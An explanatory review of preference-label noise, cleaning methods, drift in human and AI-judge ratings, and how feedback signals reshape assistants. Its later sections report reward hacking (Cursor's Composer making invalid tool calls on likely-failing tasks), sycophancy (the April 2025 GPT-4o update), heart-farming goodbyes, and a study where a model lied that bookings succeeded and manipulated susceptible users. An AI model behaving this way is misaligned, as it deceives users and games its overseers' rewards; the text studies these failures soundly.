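Having two rates per rater accounts for some biases. If a rater picks the first answer 95% of the time when it is better and 50% of the time when it is worse, a vote for the first answer less than doubles the odds that it is better. A vote for the second answer multiplies the odds that the second is better by ten, because this rater rarely picks it by mistake.

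The method needs several raters to label many of the same pairs. RE-PO doesn't, because it compares each rater with the model being trained. Like RE-PO, the method can wrongly rate people with consistent but unusual tastes as unreliable. It also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the right answer, so if most raters are swayed by confident wording, it will rate them as more reliable than the few who check the facts.

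### Finding suspect labels with a model

When each pair has only one label, trained models can substitute for additional raters. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues use the same ten-model averages that produce the soft labels in the previous section. A label is suspect if the models score the chosen answer lower than the rejected one on average. They found this for about 15% of OpenAI's summary comparisons, compared with 25% of Anthropic's pairs.

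A model's scores can expose a bad label only while many similar pairs outweigh that label in training. Once the model has memorised the label, its scores will match it, so it is safer to train on part of the data and score the rest.

Other methods use different signals:

- High training loss means that the model still finds a label surprising. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trained reward models separately on the half of Anthropic's pairs with the lowest loss and the half with the highest. The low-loss half gave better accuracy on new pairs. Many of those pairs may simply have been easier, however.
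- PerpCorrect uses the difference in perplexity between the two answers, a measure of how surprising a language model finds each text. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists it among the existing methods, but prefers to learn a weight for every label.
- An AI judge can label the pair again. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, put the cost of doing this with GPT-4o at about $350 for Anthropic's 160,000 pairs. At $1 per label, human raters would cost $160,000.

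### Remove, flip or ask an expert?

How to handle suspect labels depends on how many of them are wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 labels are wrong, and a filter flags 25, of which 15 are wrong and 10 are right. The last column uses the same formula as before.

| Treatment | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Worth in error-free pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 36 |
| Remove 25 at random | 75 | 15 | 27 |
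| Remove the flagged 25 | 75 | 5 | 56 |
| Flip the flagged 25 | 100 | 15 | 49 |
| Have an expert re-label the flagged 25 | 100 | 5 | 81 |

Removing the flagged labels works better than flipping them here because flipping makes ten correct labels wrong. Flipping becomes better once more than about 72% of the flagged labels are wrong. The last row is based on the assumptions that experts are always right and that a right answer exists.

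### Retraining on cleaned data

Yeh and Li compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. For each one, they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the cleaned data and scored its answers with a separate reward model. One method used six public reward models and treated a label as suspect if at least four disagreed with it. Another used only GPT-4o.

| Dataset | Untreated | Committee, removed | Committee, flipped | GPT-4o, removed | GPT-4o, flipped |
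|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.11 | 5.77 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.99 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.93 | 5.75 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.66 | 5.30 |

Removing the labels that the committee rejected raised the score on all four datasets. It also raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training method, including all four that used robust DPO, so correcting the loss for label noise doesn't make cleaning redundant.

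The size of the benefit is uncertain. GPT-4o judged that the committee-cleaned models won or tied in 65% to 77% of comparisons, but either of two equally good models would also score above 50% when ties count as successes. The committee and the scoring reward model may also favor similar responses, in which case cleaning with the committee would raise the reward model's scores even if people saw no improvement.

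One result on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, is hard to explain by label quality. Removing only the labels that all six models rejected lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing all labels that at least four models rejected raised it to 8.48. Without repeated runs, unstable training remains a possible explanation.

There is also no generally best amount to remove. Yeh and Li suggest removing 20% to 30%, but when they removed the pairs with the lowest leads from UltraFeedback, the score fell from 4.11 to 3.99 with 10% removed and to 3.73 with 40% removed.

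Yeh and Li compared the cleaned datasets with the full originals. The most useful comparison they left out is with random subsets of the same size. Another of their methods ignored the labels and kept the 6,000 prompts with the most descriptive tags. On Anthropic's data, which has 160,800 training pairs, this raised the score from 6.00 to 6.72. Better prompts or shorter training can evidently produce such gains, so not all of the committee's gain can count as proof that it found wrong labels.

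Liu and colleagues came closer to including a random control. They added a random sample of unchecked pairs to their starting data, then tried filtering the sample. Filtering by AI judges alone improved the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points. Showing the judges similar pairs that people had already labelled added a further 0.9 points. With human checking, the score rose 2.3 points above the starting model's. The filtered sets were smaller than the random sample, so the gains did not come from having more data. At a larger scale, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting model, while adding checked data kept improving it.

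### Why flipping sometimes works

Liu and colleagues also got better results by flipping labels. They trained their best model on 26 million checked pairs and on discarded pairs with the labels reversed. It averaged 88.6 on seven tests, compared with 85.8 for the same model trained without the reversed pairs.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues flipped the 10% of Anthropic's labels with the lowest average leads, retrained the reward model and used it to train an assistant. On 100 hostile prompts, GPT-4-turbo preferred the new assistant 66 times and the ordinary one 10 times. On 100 requests for help, each won 20 times and the rest were ties.

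Both of these projects trained reward models, whereas Yeh and Li trained the assistant directly. A reward model only needs to learn which answer is worse, but Yeh and Li's assistant first imitated the chosen answers, so flipping a label also changed the text it imitated. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Both answers to such prompts tend to be generic or invented, and flipping the label just makes the assistant imitate the other one.

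Cleaning can also make a reward model look worse. In experiments by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the untreated reward model reached higher peak accuracy on the original test labels than the models trained to resist noise. This advantage disappeared when GPT-4 supplied the test labels. The researchers conclude that the untreated model had learned the errors in the original labels, though GPT-4's biases could explain part of the change.

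### Errors, hard cases and minority views

The main objection to filtering is that a label can look wrong because the pair is hard or because the rater belongs to a minority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the common advice to drop pairs with less than 70% agreement. With three raters, this removes every pair on which they disagree.

Take pairs like the two answers to the panicking user, where 73% of people prefer the warm answer and nobody is mistaken. Three raters are unanimous on only 41% of such pairs:

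$$0.73^3 + 0.27^3 = 0.389 + 0.020 = 0.409$$

Of the remaining pairs, 95% favour the warm answer. The filter has corrected no errors, but it has reduced the minority from 27% to 5% and tripled the warm answer's lead from 1 point to 3.

Raters often disagree about pairs in real datasets even when neither answer contains an error, as in most of the contested pairs that Zhang and colleagues read. Nvidia excluded pairs with large disagreements from HelpSteer3, partly because it considered them too subjective. Removing inconsistent raters is also risky, since Ghafouri and colleagues report that it reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

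However, Yeh and Li found poor prompts among the rejected pairs, and losing those does little harm to any group of users. Checking data also doesn't have to remove hard cases. Liu and colleagues looked for new pairs similar to those their reward model got wrong, and had AI judges label them using human examples as a guide. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5%, compared with 49.3% for the company's earlier model of the same size.

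That result concerns pairs with a correct answer, so it supports careful re-labelling of factual and technical questions but provides little evidence about questions of taste or values. In their large-scale stage, Liu and colleagues also kept labels that matched the current reward model's predictions without checking them further, which would preserve any bias that the labels and the model shared.

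A developer can test a filter for bad labels before using it. Five raters from each of two different groups could judge 300 of the answer pairs that it flags, which would cost $3,000 at $1 per label. If one group often chooses the answer that the flagged label favoured, the filter would remove that group's preferences.

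## Do the preferences in feedback data change over time?

A label can also look wrong because preferences have changed. If last year's raters liked reassurance and this year's are tired of it, a filter trained on the older labels will flag the newer ones as mistakes. Preference drift is a lasting change in how raters, users or AI judges assess comparable answers. There is good evidence that people's idea of an acceptable answer drifts, and that an AI judge's verdicts can change abruptly when a new version replaces it. There is much less evidence on whether people's choices between two answers drift, although most preference training uses such choices.

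### Where a change can come from

Raters' standards can change while they work, which Shankar and colleagues (2024) call "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners grade a language model's attempts to list the well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first failed any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns.

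One participant twice marked an answer as bad just to match earlier grades, even though they didn't believe it was bad. A rater who does this looks consistent, but the labels no longer record what the rater thinks.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes among experts and lay users, and raised the question of whether these changes were genuine or only reactions to the particular answers on screen. A developer could test this by showing two groups the same answers in different orders. If the groups end up with different criteria, the order influenced their criteria.

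Tiredness can change labels during a shift too, but that isn't drift if the rater recovers overnight.

Preferences in the data can also change without any rater changing their mind. A developer may hire a new vendor or rewrite the instructions. Users who once asked an assistant for trivia may come to rely on it at work and expect more of it. Facts change as well. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) checked time-sensitive questions in five widely used tests of factual accuracy and found that between 24% and 64% of the reference answers no longer matched the facts. A rater may now prefer a different answer to such a question while applying the same standards as before.

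### When the answers change instead

Labels can also shift because the answers improve. Suppose that last year the warm answer to the panicking user scored 2 and the blunt one scored 1, so raters chose the warm one 73% of the time. This year a new model writes a better blunt answer, still brisk but with a rehearsal plan, that scores 2.5. Raters now choose the warm answer only 38% of the time. They like warmth as much as before, but a developer who tracked only how often warm answers win would conclude that their tastes had changed.

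If raters become more demanding at the same pace as the models improve, better answers can also hide a change in the raters' preferences. Researchers can detect such a change only by having people judge the same answers to the same prompts at different times.

### Telling drift from noise

People judge the same answers inconsistently, so a changed label is weak evidence that their preferences have changed. Asking the same questions in three rounds can separate inconsistency from real change. Suppose raters score the same answers in January, April and July, and each score is the rater's unchanging real view plus a random error. The correlation between any two rounds is then $R$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real views, regardless of the time between them.

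If the views themselves drift, each interval weakens the link between them by a factor $\rho$, which is below 1:

$$\text{noise only: } r_{12}=r_{23}=r_{13}=R \qquad\quad \text{drift: } r_{12}=r_{23}=R\rho,\quad r_{13}=R\rho^2$$

| Invented example | January–April | April–July | January–July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only ($R$ = 0.60) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Drift ($R$ = 0.75, $\rho$ = 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

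With two rounds, the cases look identical. A third round gives $\rho$ = 0.48/0.60 = 0.8 and $R$ = 0.60²/0.48 = 0.75 for the drifting raters. They make fewer random errors than the other raters, but their views change between rounds.

The test has some weaknesses. With only 100 repeated scores, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.13, which is enough to hide the fall. Raters who remember their recent scores will repeat them, which raises the short-interval correlations and can look like drift. Correlations also don't detect a change that all raters share. If every rater becomes ten points harsher, all three correlations stay the same, so researchers have to compare the average scores too.

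When no rater has judged the same pair twice, a developer can split the data by date, train a reward model on the early labels, and compare its accuracy on early and late held-out pairs. Lower accuracy on the late pairs could mean that preferences changed, but it could also mean that those pairs are harder or their labels more careless. A second model, trained on the late labels, helps to tell these explanations apart. The figures below are also invented.

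| Reward model | Accuracy on 2024 labels | Accuracy on 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2024 labels | 72% | 65% |
| Trained on 2026 labels, if preferences drifted | 66% | 71% |
| Trained on 2026 labels, if the new labels are only noisier | 70% | 65% |

If preferences have drifted, each model does best on labels from its own period. New kinds of answers could produce the same pattern, since a reward model is usually better at judging the sort of text it was trained on. To tell which has happened, the developer can have today's raters relabel 500 of the 2024 test pairs. If the 2024 model matches only 65% of the new labels, the judgements have changed, but if it still matches about 72%, the change is in the answers or prompts. Before attributing a drop in accuracy to drift, the developer should also check that today's raters agree with one another as often as the earlier raters did,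 because careless labelling would lower accuracy too.

### The same people, asked again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a study with enough sessions to separate drift from noise. The 404 participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session.

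Participants departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on how hard the comparison was. At the upper end, any two of a person's answers to the same comparison would differ about a third of the time. Noise alone could explain that, but Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which random slips alone would not produce. For participants whose answers and models were both unstable, models trained to predict their choices also became less accurate over time.

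Some participants came to use fewer of the patients' characteristics, such as the years of life a transplant would add or the number of dependent children, while other participants seemed to vary at random. The first group may have settled on a rule they found fairer or just on a quicker way to do the task, and we can't tell which from their choices. The study is good evidence that people's choices can drift within days, but it doesn't show that their preferences between assistant answers do.

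A smaller study, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), did use real assistant conversations. Eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. The second request came after an email suggested that the person might have acted on the advice. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them (p = 0.045). However, the study tested five qualities, and if those tests were independent, there would be about a 21% chance of at least one result this strong even if nothing had changed.

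One participant explained that they had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy had been repealed. They had wanted an accurate answer all along, so their standards hadn't changed. A later rating can therefore be more accurate than the first even when the person's preferences stay the same. The repeated surveys also made another participant more suspicious of the assistant's flattery, so measuring people's judgements may have changed those judgements.

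### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The largest body of evidence comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and pick a winner, call a tie or say both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed, then measured how the votes on each pair changed over time. The table shows the results for 2024, when people cast 92% of these votes.

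| Outcome for the same pair of models | Change per month |
|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | −1.96 points |
| Tie | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model's share of the wins | 0.00 points |

People rejected both answers more and more often, but when they picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often as before. Over the whole period, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from an average of 17.1%. Most pairs were on the site for only a few months, so this trend combines many shorter ones. Among the few pairs that visitors judged for at least six months, the share rose more slowly, by 1.10 points a month.

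Votes became harsher over time, and changes in who was voting explain only part of this. Among voters active for at least a month, individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers' first votes were also harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. The log identifies voters by network address, so some "voters" may be households or offices.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the prompts had become harder. The log doesn't contain the prompts, but it labels their language, type and difficulty. The rise was still 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts with a single question. It also continued between changes to the site's design. An increase in difficulty that the labels don't capture could still account for some of the rise.

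This change barely shows in the site's overall figures because the models improved at the same time. By August 2024, the average model on the site would be expected to beat the average model of May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet visitors called both answers bad in 20.6% of votes, compared with 19.4% at the start.

The harsher ratings affect training most when raters judge one answer at a time. A reply that got a thumbs-up in 2023 might have got a thumbs-down in 2024, so a developer who pools the two years of data mixes two standards. Asking raters to choose between two answers mostly avoids this problem, because a rater who dislikes both must still pick one.

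People's choices may still have changed even though the last row of the table is flat, because the row is an average over many pairs and opposite changes could cancel out. If voters came to prefer brisk answers to warm ones, some strong models would gain and others would lose. The stronger model's share also fell by several points in 2023, when there were few votes. The log ends in August 2024, but the site had collected over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), so its operators could run a longer test.

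Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models with the most data, by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. They can't tell whether voters raised their standards or just noticed more flaws, but most of the rise was shared across models. When they estimated the monthly change from other models' pairs and subtracted it, only 0.19 points remained. A company that keeps some old models in its tests can therefore correct for most of the drift.

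### New versions of AI judges

An AI judge can change suddenly when its provider releases a new version. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers may also update or retire a model without notice. The recent measurements concern research papers and proposals rather than assistant answers, but they show how large the changes can be.

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), earlier and later versions of two AI models reviewed the same submissions. From the earlier version to the later one, the share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus (183 papers) and by 53 for Google's Gemini (60 papers). Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers, so random inconsistency can't explain the drop.

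A new version of a model can be more lenient or stricter than the old one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient. The new Gemma was stricter on a set of specially chosen test items, but not clearly so on ordinary proposals. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. If a developer had selected the top 30% of proposals by score, changing the version would have replaced 37% of the selection for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. A little of this turnover comes from randomness in the judges' answers.

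Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for an item $x$ as

$$s(x) = g\big(w \cdot z(x) + b\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ holds the judge's assessments of separate qualities, such as soundness and novelty, and $w$ is the weight it gives to each. The judge's general leniency is $b$, and $g$ turns the total into a final score. A new version can change any of these. The third column below applies their scheme to preference labels.

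| What changes | Effect on scores | Effect on preference labels | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency ($b$) | All scores rise or fall | None, if one version scores both answers | Adjust the scale |
| Weights ($w$) | Some items change places | Some labels reverse | Score everything again |
| Final score ($g$) becomes flat | Most items get the same score | Many pairs become ties | Don't use the new version for this task |

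A change in a judge's leniency still causes errors if the old version scored one answer and the new version scored the other. If the new version is one point stricter, it gives an equally good answer a score one point lower.

Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 test calls on fixed items before a new judge goes into use, to find out which change has occurred. They set the test's thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the test also gave the right diagnosis for two later pairs of models. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses fixed items with human labels to separate a change in the judge from a change in the system it monitors. Because the items stay the same, any shift in the judge's scores on them means that the judge has changed.

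### What the public datasets lack

None of these studies tests whether people's choices between the same two assistant answers change over months or years. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the popular training datasets can't be used for such a test because they lack the repeated items or dates it requires.

Research on training methods often assumes drift and simulates it. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) simulated drift by switching between reward models, or between the opinions of different groups, partway through a dataset. Such experiments can test whether a method works when preferences drift, but not how often or how quickly they drift in practice.

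Developers could collect the missing evidence fairly cheaply. If five regular raters judged the same 300 pairs every four months, the labels would cost $4,500 a year at $1 each. Developers would also need to record the date, rater and instruction version with every label.

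## How does a change in feedback alter an assistant's behaviour?

Feedback can change an assistant in three ways. The developer may retrain it on newer labels. The developer may also change which signals are used in training and how much weight each gets, which can alter the assistant's behaviour even if users want the same things as before. Finally, the assistant may change its users, whose reactions are then used to train the next version.

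### Retraining on newer labels

Retraining can exaggerate a small change in people's preferences, or hide it. Suppose 55% of last year's raters preferred the warm answer to the panicking user, but 45% of this year's raters do. The warm answer's lead falls from 0.2 points to −0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, an assistant fully trained on last year's labels gives the warm answer 88% of the time, and one trained on this year's gives it 12% of the time. If the developer instead adds 10,000 new labels to 90,000 old ones, raters preferred the warm answer in 54% of the combined labels, and the assistant gives it 83% of the time.

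The fastest published example comes from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions to the current version. Cursor turns the reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a trial against the previous version, the updated model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The company gives no margins of error.

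A badly designed reward can teach an assistant bad behaviour even when the reactions it learns from are recent. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. Attempting a task with a 30% chance of success then scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, while a discarded example scores 0, so making an invalid call is better than attempting the task properly. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor began counting those calls as failures.

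Cursor's Composer model also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. An outsider who saw only the extra questions might have mistakenly concluded that programmers had started to prefer being asked.

### How a new signal reverses a ranking

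Developers usually train on several scores at once. In the simplest arrangement, the total reward is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = w_1\,r_1(x,y) + w_2\,r_2(x,y)$$

Suppose the panicking user says that rehearsing only makes things worse and asks whether to skip it. The assistant could candidly recommend one short practice run anyway, or it could agree and tell the user to trust their instincts. The main reward model scores the candid answer higher, but a second model, trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, scores the agreeable one higher because people tend to favour answers that agree with them. All the numbers here are invented.

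| | Main score | Thumbs score | Total, weights 1 and 0 | Total, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total, weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Agreeable answer | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The ranking reverses once the thumbs score has more than a third of the weight. With the same $\beta$ and reference model as before, even the agreeable answer's 0.2-point lead in the last column gives it odds of 7.4 to 1. The change in weights alone causes the reversal, since the scores, and therefore people's opinions of both answers, stay the same.

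The effect of each weight depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. If the thumbs scores were twice as far apart, giving them a fifth of the total weight would be enough to cancel the candid answer's lead.

Several changes that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. If three adjustments each cut the candid answer's 1-point lead by 0.4 points, that answer stays ahead after any one or two of them but falls 0.2 points behind after all three. A developer who tests each adjustment alone would see the candid answer ahead in every test.

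### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and every user had it by the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). The next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

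OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own and were meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

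OpenAI called this an "early assessment", and the evidence it published doesn't support a firmer conclusion. It gave no weights and didn't report retraining the model with one change removed at a time. It is also unclear how new the thumbs data was. In its first explanation, OpenAI described such ratings as a normal part of shaping ChatGPT, but in its second it said the update introduced the thumbs signal. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI hadn't used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for years. Both explanations can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other form.

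Before its release, the update generally did well in offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the offline tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the rest keep the old one, suggested that users liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these few impressions against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

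The A/B test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing the training had rewarded. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them, and users in a trial will like the result. Only the expert testers applied a different standard.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that users in the trial preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

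The investigation also found that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, indicated the same when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it can't explain the March version's sycophancy and at most made an existing tendency worse.

None of this shows that people's preferences had changed. OpenAI changed the signals, and users could have liked flattery just as much a year earlier, when their ratings counted for less. The angry reaction after the release isn't evidence of a change either. The complaints came from the most vocal users, not a random sample, and people may give a compliment a thumbs-up at first but find it annoying after many repetitions.

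OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it collects feedback. But commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo from October 2025 set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

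### Changing one weight and nothing else

Meta has published the kind of experiment that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on predicted hearts. Each score applied to its own set of prompts, so this isn't quite the weighted sum above. The team randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

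| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The three groups used the chatbot under the same conditions, so a change in what people wanted can't explain the differences. The gains are small in absolute terms. Users give a heart to about one reply in 1,000, so a 28% increase means roughly three more hearts per 10,000 replies. The 9.7% figure is also uncertain, with a 95% range from just under 1% to nearly 19%.

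The team traced the goodbyes to the training data. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model picked up this link, and the assistant learned to end conversations. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without them.

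Han and colleagues had good reasons to trust the signal. Across ten earlier models, predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual number, and people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to return the following week. But those ten models hadn't been optimised for hearts, so the correlation didn't rule out over-optimisation.

### The goblins

OpenAI later traced an odder habit to a single reward. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mostly in metaphors. When the habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, the company found that it was concentrated in the optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The word appeared about 78 times as often per reply with that personality as in the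 rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of goblins became more common with those instructions, they increased by almost the same proportion without them.

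The habit could also spread through training data. OpenAI reuses some of a model's answers as examples for later models to imitate, and it found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. A habit could therefore outlast the reward that created it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

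This is better evidence than OpenAI offered for the GPT-4o update, because the company compared rewards for answers to the same tasks and tracked the habit through training. It still isn't proof, because the company doesn't report training a second model without the reward, and nobody outside OpenAI can check the figures. Mentions of goblins are also much easier to count than instances of flattery.

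### When the assistant changes its users

In the GPT-4o case, users' tastes may have stayed the same while OpenAI gave them more weight. In a feedback loop, the assistant influences how people react, and training then rewards the kinds of influence that led to favourable reactions.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this loop with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to be safe. In each round, it talked to users played by other language models, which rated its replies positively or negatively. The researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice on risky decisions, and politics.

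Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. In the booking conversations, for example, users disliked hearing that the booking tool had failed, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies about their personal problems. The assistant learned to give those users such replies and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. The exact solution to the training objective, given in the first section, suggests why so small a group can matter. The best probability for each answer depends on the scores for that prompt, not on how common the prompt is. If the conversation contains clues to which kind of user is present, the prompts from the 2% have their own best answers. Without such clues, the other users' ratings would outweigh theirs.

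The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. Having an AI judge remove harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking test, this stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and they showed none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

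The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers wrote instructions that made some of them reward bad replies. Williams and colleagues admit that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The users also rated replies by the same rules in every round. The experiments therefore show that an assistant can learn to exploit people's reactions, but not that it changes what they want over months of use.

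Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied the feedback loop between people and an AI system, starting with a mathematical model. In the model, each person in a group estimates an unknown number from their own noisy measurements. They tell the system what they believe, the system combines the reports, and everyone adjusts their estimate towards its answer. People mistakenly treat the answer as independent evidence, when it partly repeats what they told the system.

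Let $N$ be the number of participants, including the AI system. The system gives each person's report a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the system's answer a weight of $\lambda_2$. The group settles on a wrong value if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people and both weights set to 0.1, one unit of confidence from one person adds 0.1 to the system's confidence. The system passes a tenth of that, 0.01, to each of the 100 people, so one full unit comes back. With higher weights, more confidence comes back than went in. The group then counts its earliest measurements repeatedly, and their influence grows exponentially while new evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. In simulations, the group approached the truth when the number of people multiplied by the two weights was 0.9, and all 15 runs settled on a wrong value when it was 1.1.

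"Wrong" here means only that the group never reaches the exact value, and the theorem doesn't give the size of the error. Qiu and colleagues point out that people trust a report less when it pools a larger crowd, so a large $N$ doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. Fact-checking, and knowledge that a model gains from sources other than its users, push the group towards the correct value.

In a further experiment, 100 copies of a small OpenAI model held opinions on four contested topics and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's own views. The opinions converged near one end of the scale on every topic. But the instructions told the copies how much to trust the authority, and 100 copies of one model may converge more easily than 100 people.

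Qiu and colleagues took their evidence from real users from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were, and whether the trend changed when the site switched to a new version of a model. By their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other influences, all six measures of variety pointed downward after new versions, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

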